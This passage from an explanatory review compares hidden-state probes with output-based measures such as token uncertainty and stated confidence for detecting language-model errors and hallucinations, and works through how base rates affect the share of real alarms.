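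For agents, which call external tools, the output may be a better indicator of errors than internal states. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (Bhandari and Lingthep, 2026) compared a hidden-state probe with the uncertainty in the tokens of each tool call. In ordinary use, the AUROCs for Qwen2.5 7B were 0.62 for the probe and 0.80 for token uncertainty. When an attack tried to override the system's instructions, the probe for Qwen2.5 14B fell to 0.43, while token uncertainty stayed at 0.76. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. The probe was also at a disadvantage because it read a single token before the call, while the output measures used the call itself.

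### Why other comparisons favour hidden states

How useful hidden states seem depends on the baseline they are compared with. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used 50 questions to calculate the difference between the average hidden state for right answers and the average for wrong ones. They then chose the answer option whose hidden state lay furthest in that direction. This raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on school science questions from 48% to 80%.

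The 48% came from scoring each option by how probable its words were after the question. This method penalizes correct answers with unusual wording, and the prompt never lists the options together. A common alternative lists the options in the prompt and compares the probabilities of their letters. The 80% therefore does not show that the direction would be more accurate than the model's own choice from such a list.

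The gains were largest (38 to 52 percentage points) on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this partly to the baseline, which scores answers by probability and so favors confident answers, which are often wrong on such questions. When a model wrote five answers to each trivia question, using the direction from the science questions to choose among them did no better than taking the model's default answer (35.3% versus 36.0% correct).

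Other favourable results use a model's stated confidence as the baseline. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested Qwen2-VL 2B on degraded photographs. Its average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90, even in low light, where its accuracy was 22%. An internal confidence measure detected the errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.99. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes detected a corrupted intermediate step in a computation, while stated confidence mostly reflected whether the final answer looked plausible. Asking a model how sure it is can therefore be a poor check, but these experiments do not show that a probe would beat token probabilities or repeated sampling.

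Faulty software can also make an output baseline look weak. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) found that a standard tool for computing P(True) looked for the word "True" at a position where the model writes something else. For Qwen3 4B, the resulting AUROC was 0.42 on general-knowledge questions and 0.19 on trivia. Changing the prompt so that the tool read the right position raised the general-knowledge average by 0.13.

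Labelled examples give probes a further advantage. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear model trained on hidden states often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answers did, especially for less common statistics. This held for language models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The linear model was usually trained on a few dozen correct values, which can teach it the right scale as well as how to extract information already in the hidden states. Labels don't fully explain the result, though, because the linear model also beat the written answers in tests without any labels for the statistic being estimated.

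A probe trained on one kind of question may fail on another. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) compared 19 sets of features and found that raw hidden states worked well on familiar data, while more structured features held up better on new data.

### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose 1% of a model's statements are wrong, and a detector flags 90% of the wrong statements and 5% of the correct ones. In 10,000 statements, the results would be:

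| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 wrong statements | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 correct statements | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are real. For at least half to be real, the detector could flag no more than about 0.9% of correct statements.

The AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, so it does not reflect this problem. In the captions that Chen and colleagues studied, about 21% of the tested objects were hallucinations. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, about 83% of alarms on these captions would be real. A detector tested on them could look far more useful than it would be for a model that rarely makes mistakes.

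Sending flagged statements to a second check is safer than replacing them automatically. The absent-object detector built on LLaVA's neurons automatically replaced the model's answers, and it wrongly rejected many objects that were present. If a second check has the same rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it keeps 81 of the 90 real alarms and about 25 of the 495 false ones, so 77% of the remaining alarms are real.

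Two detectors that rely on the same shortcut do not meet that condition. Chen and colleagues combined their detectors step by step for LLaVA-1.5 13B and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many alarms are real at different thresholds. Position alone scored 0.51, and adding SVAR and PAS, which depend on position, raised the score only to 0.53. Adding Contextual Lens and GLSim raised it to 0.61, and adding Internal Confidence raised it to 0.66. The two output measures were the weakest detectors on their own for this model, but adding them raised the score to 0.71.
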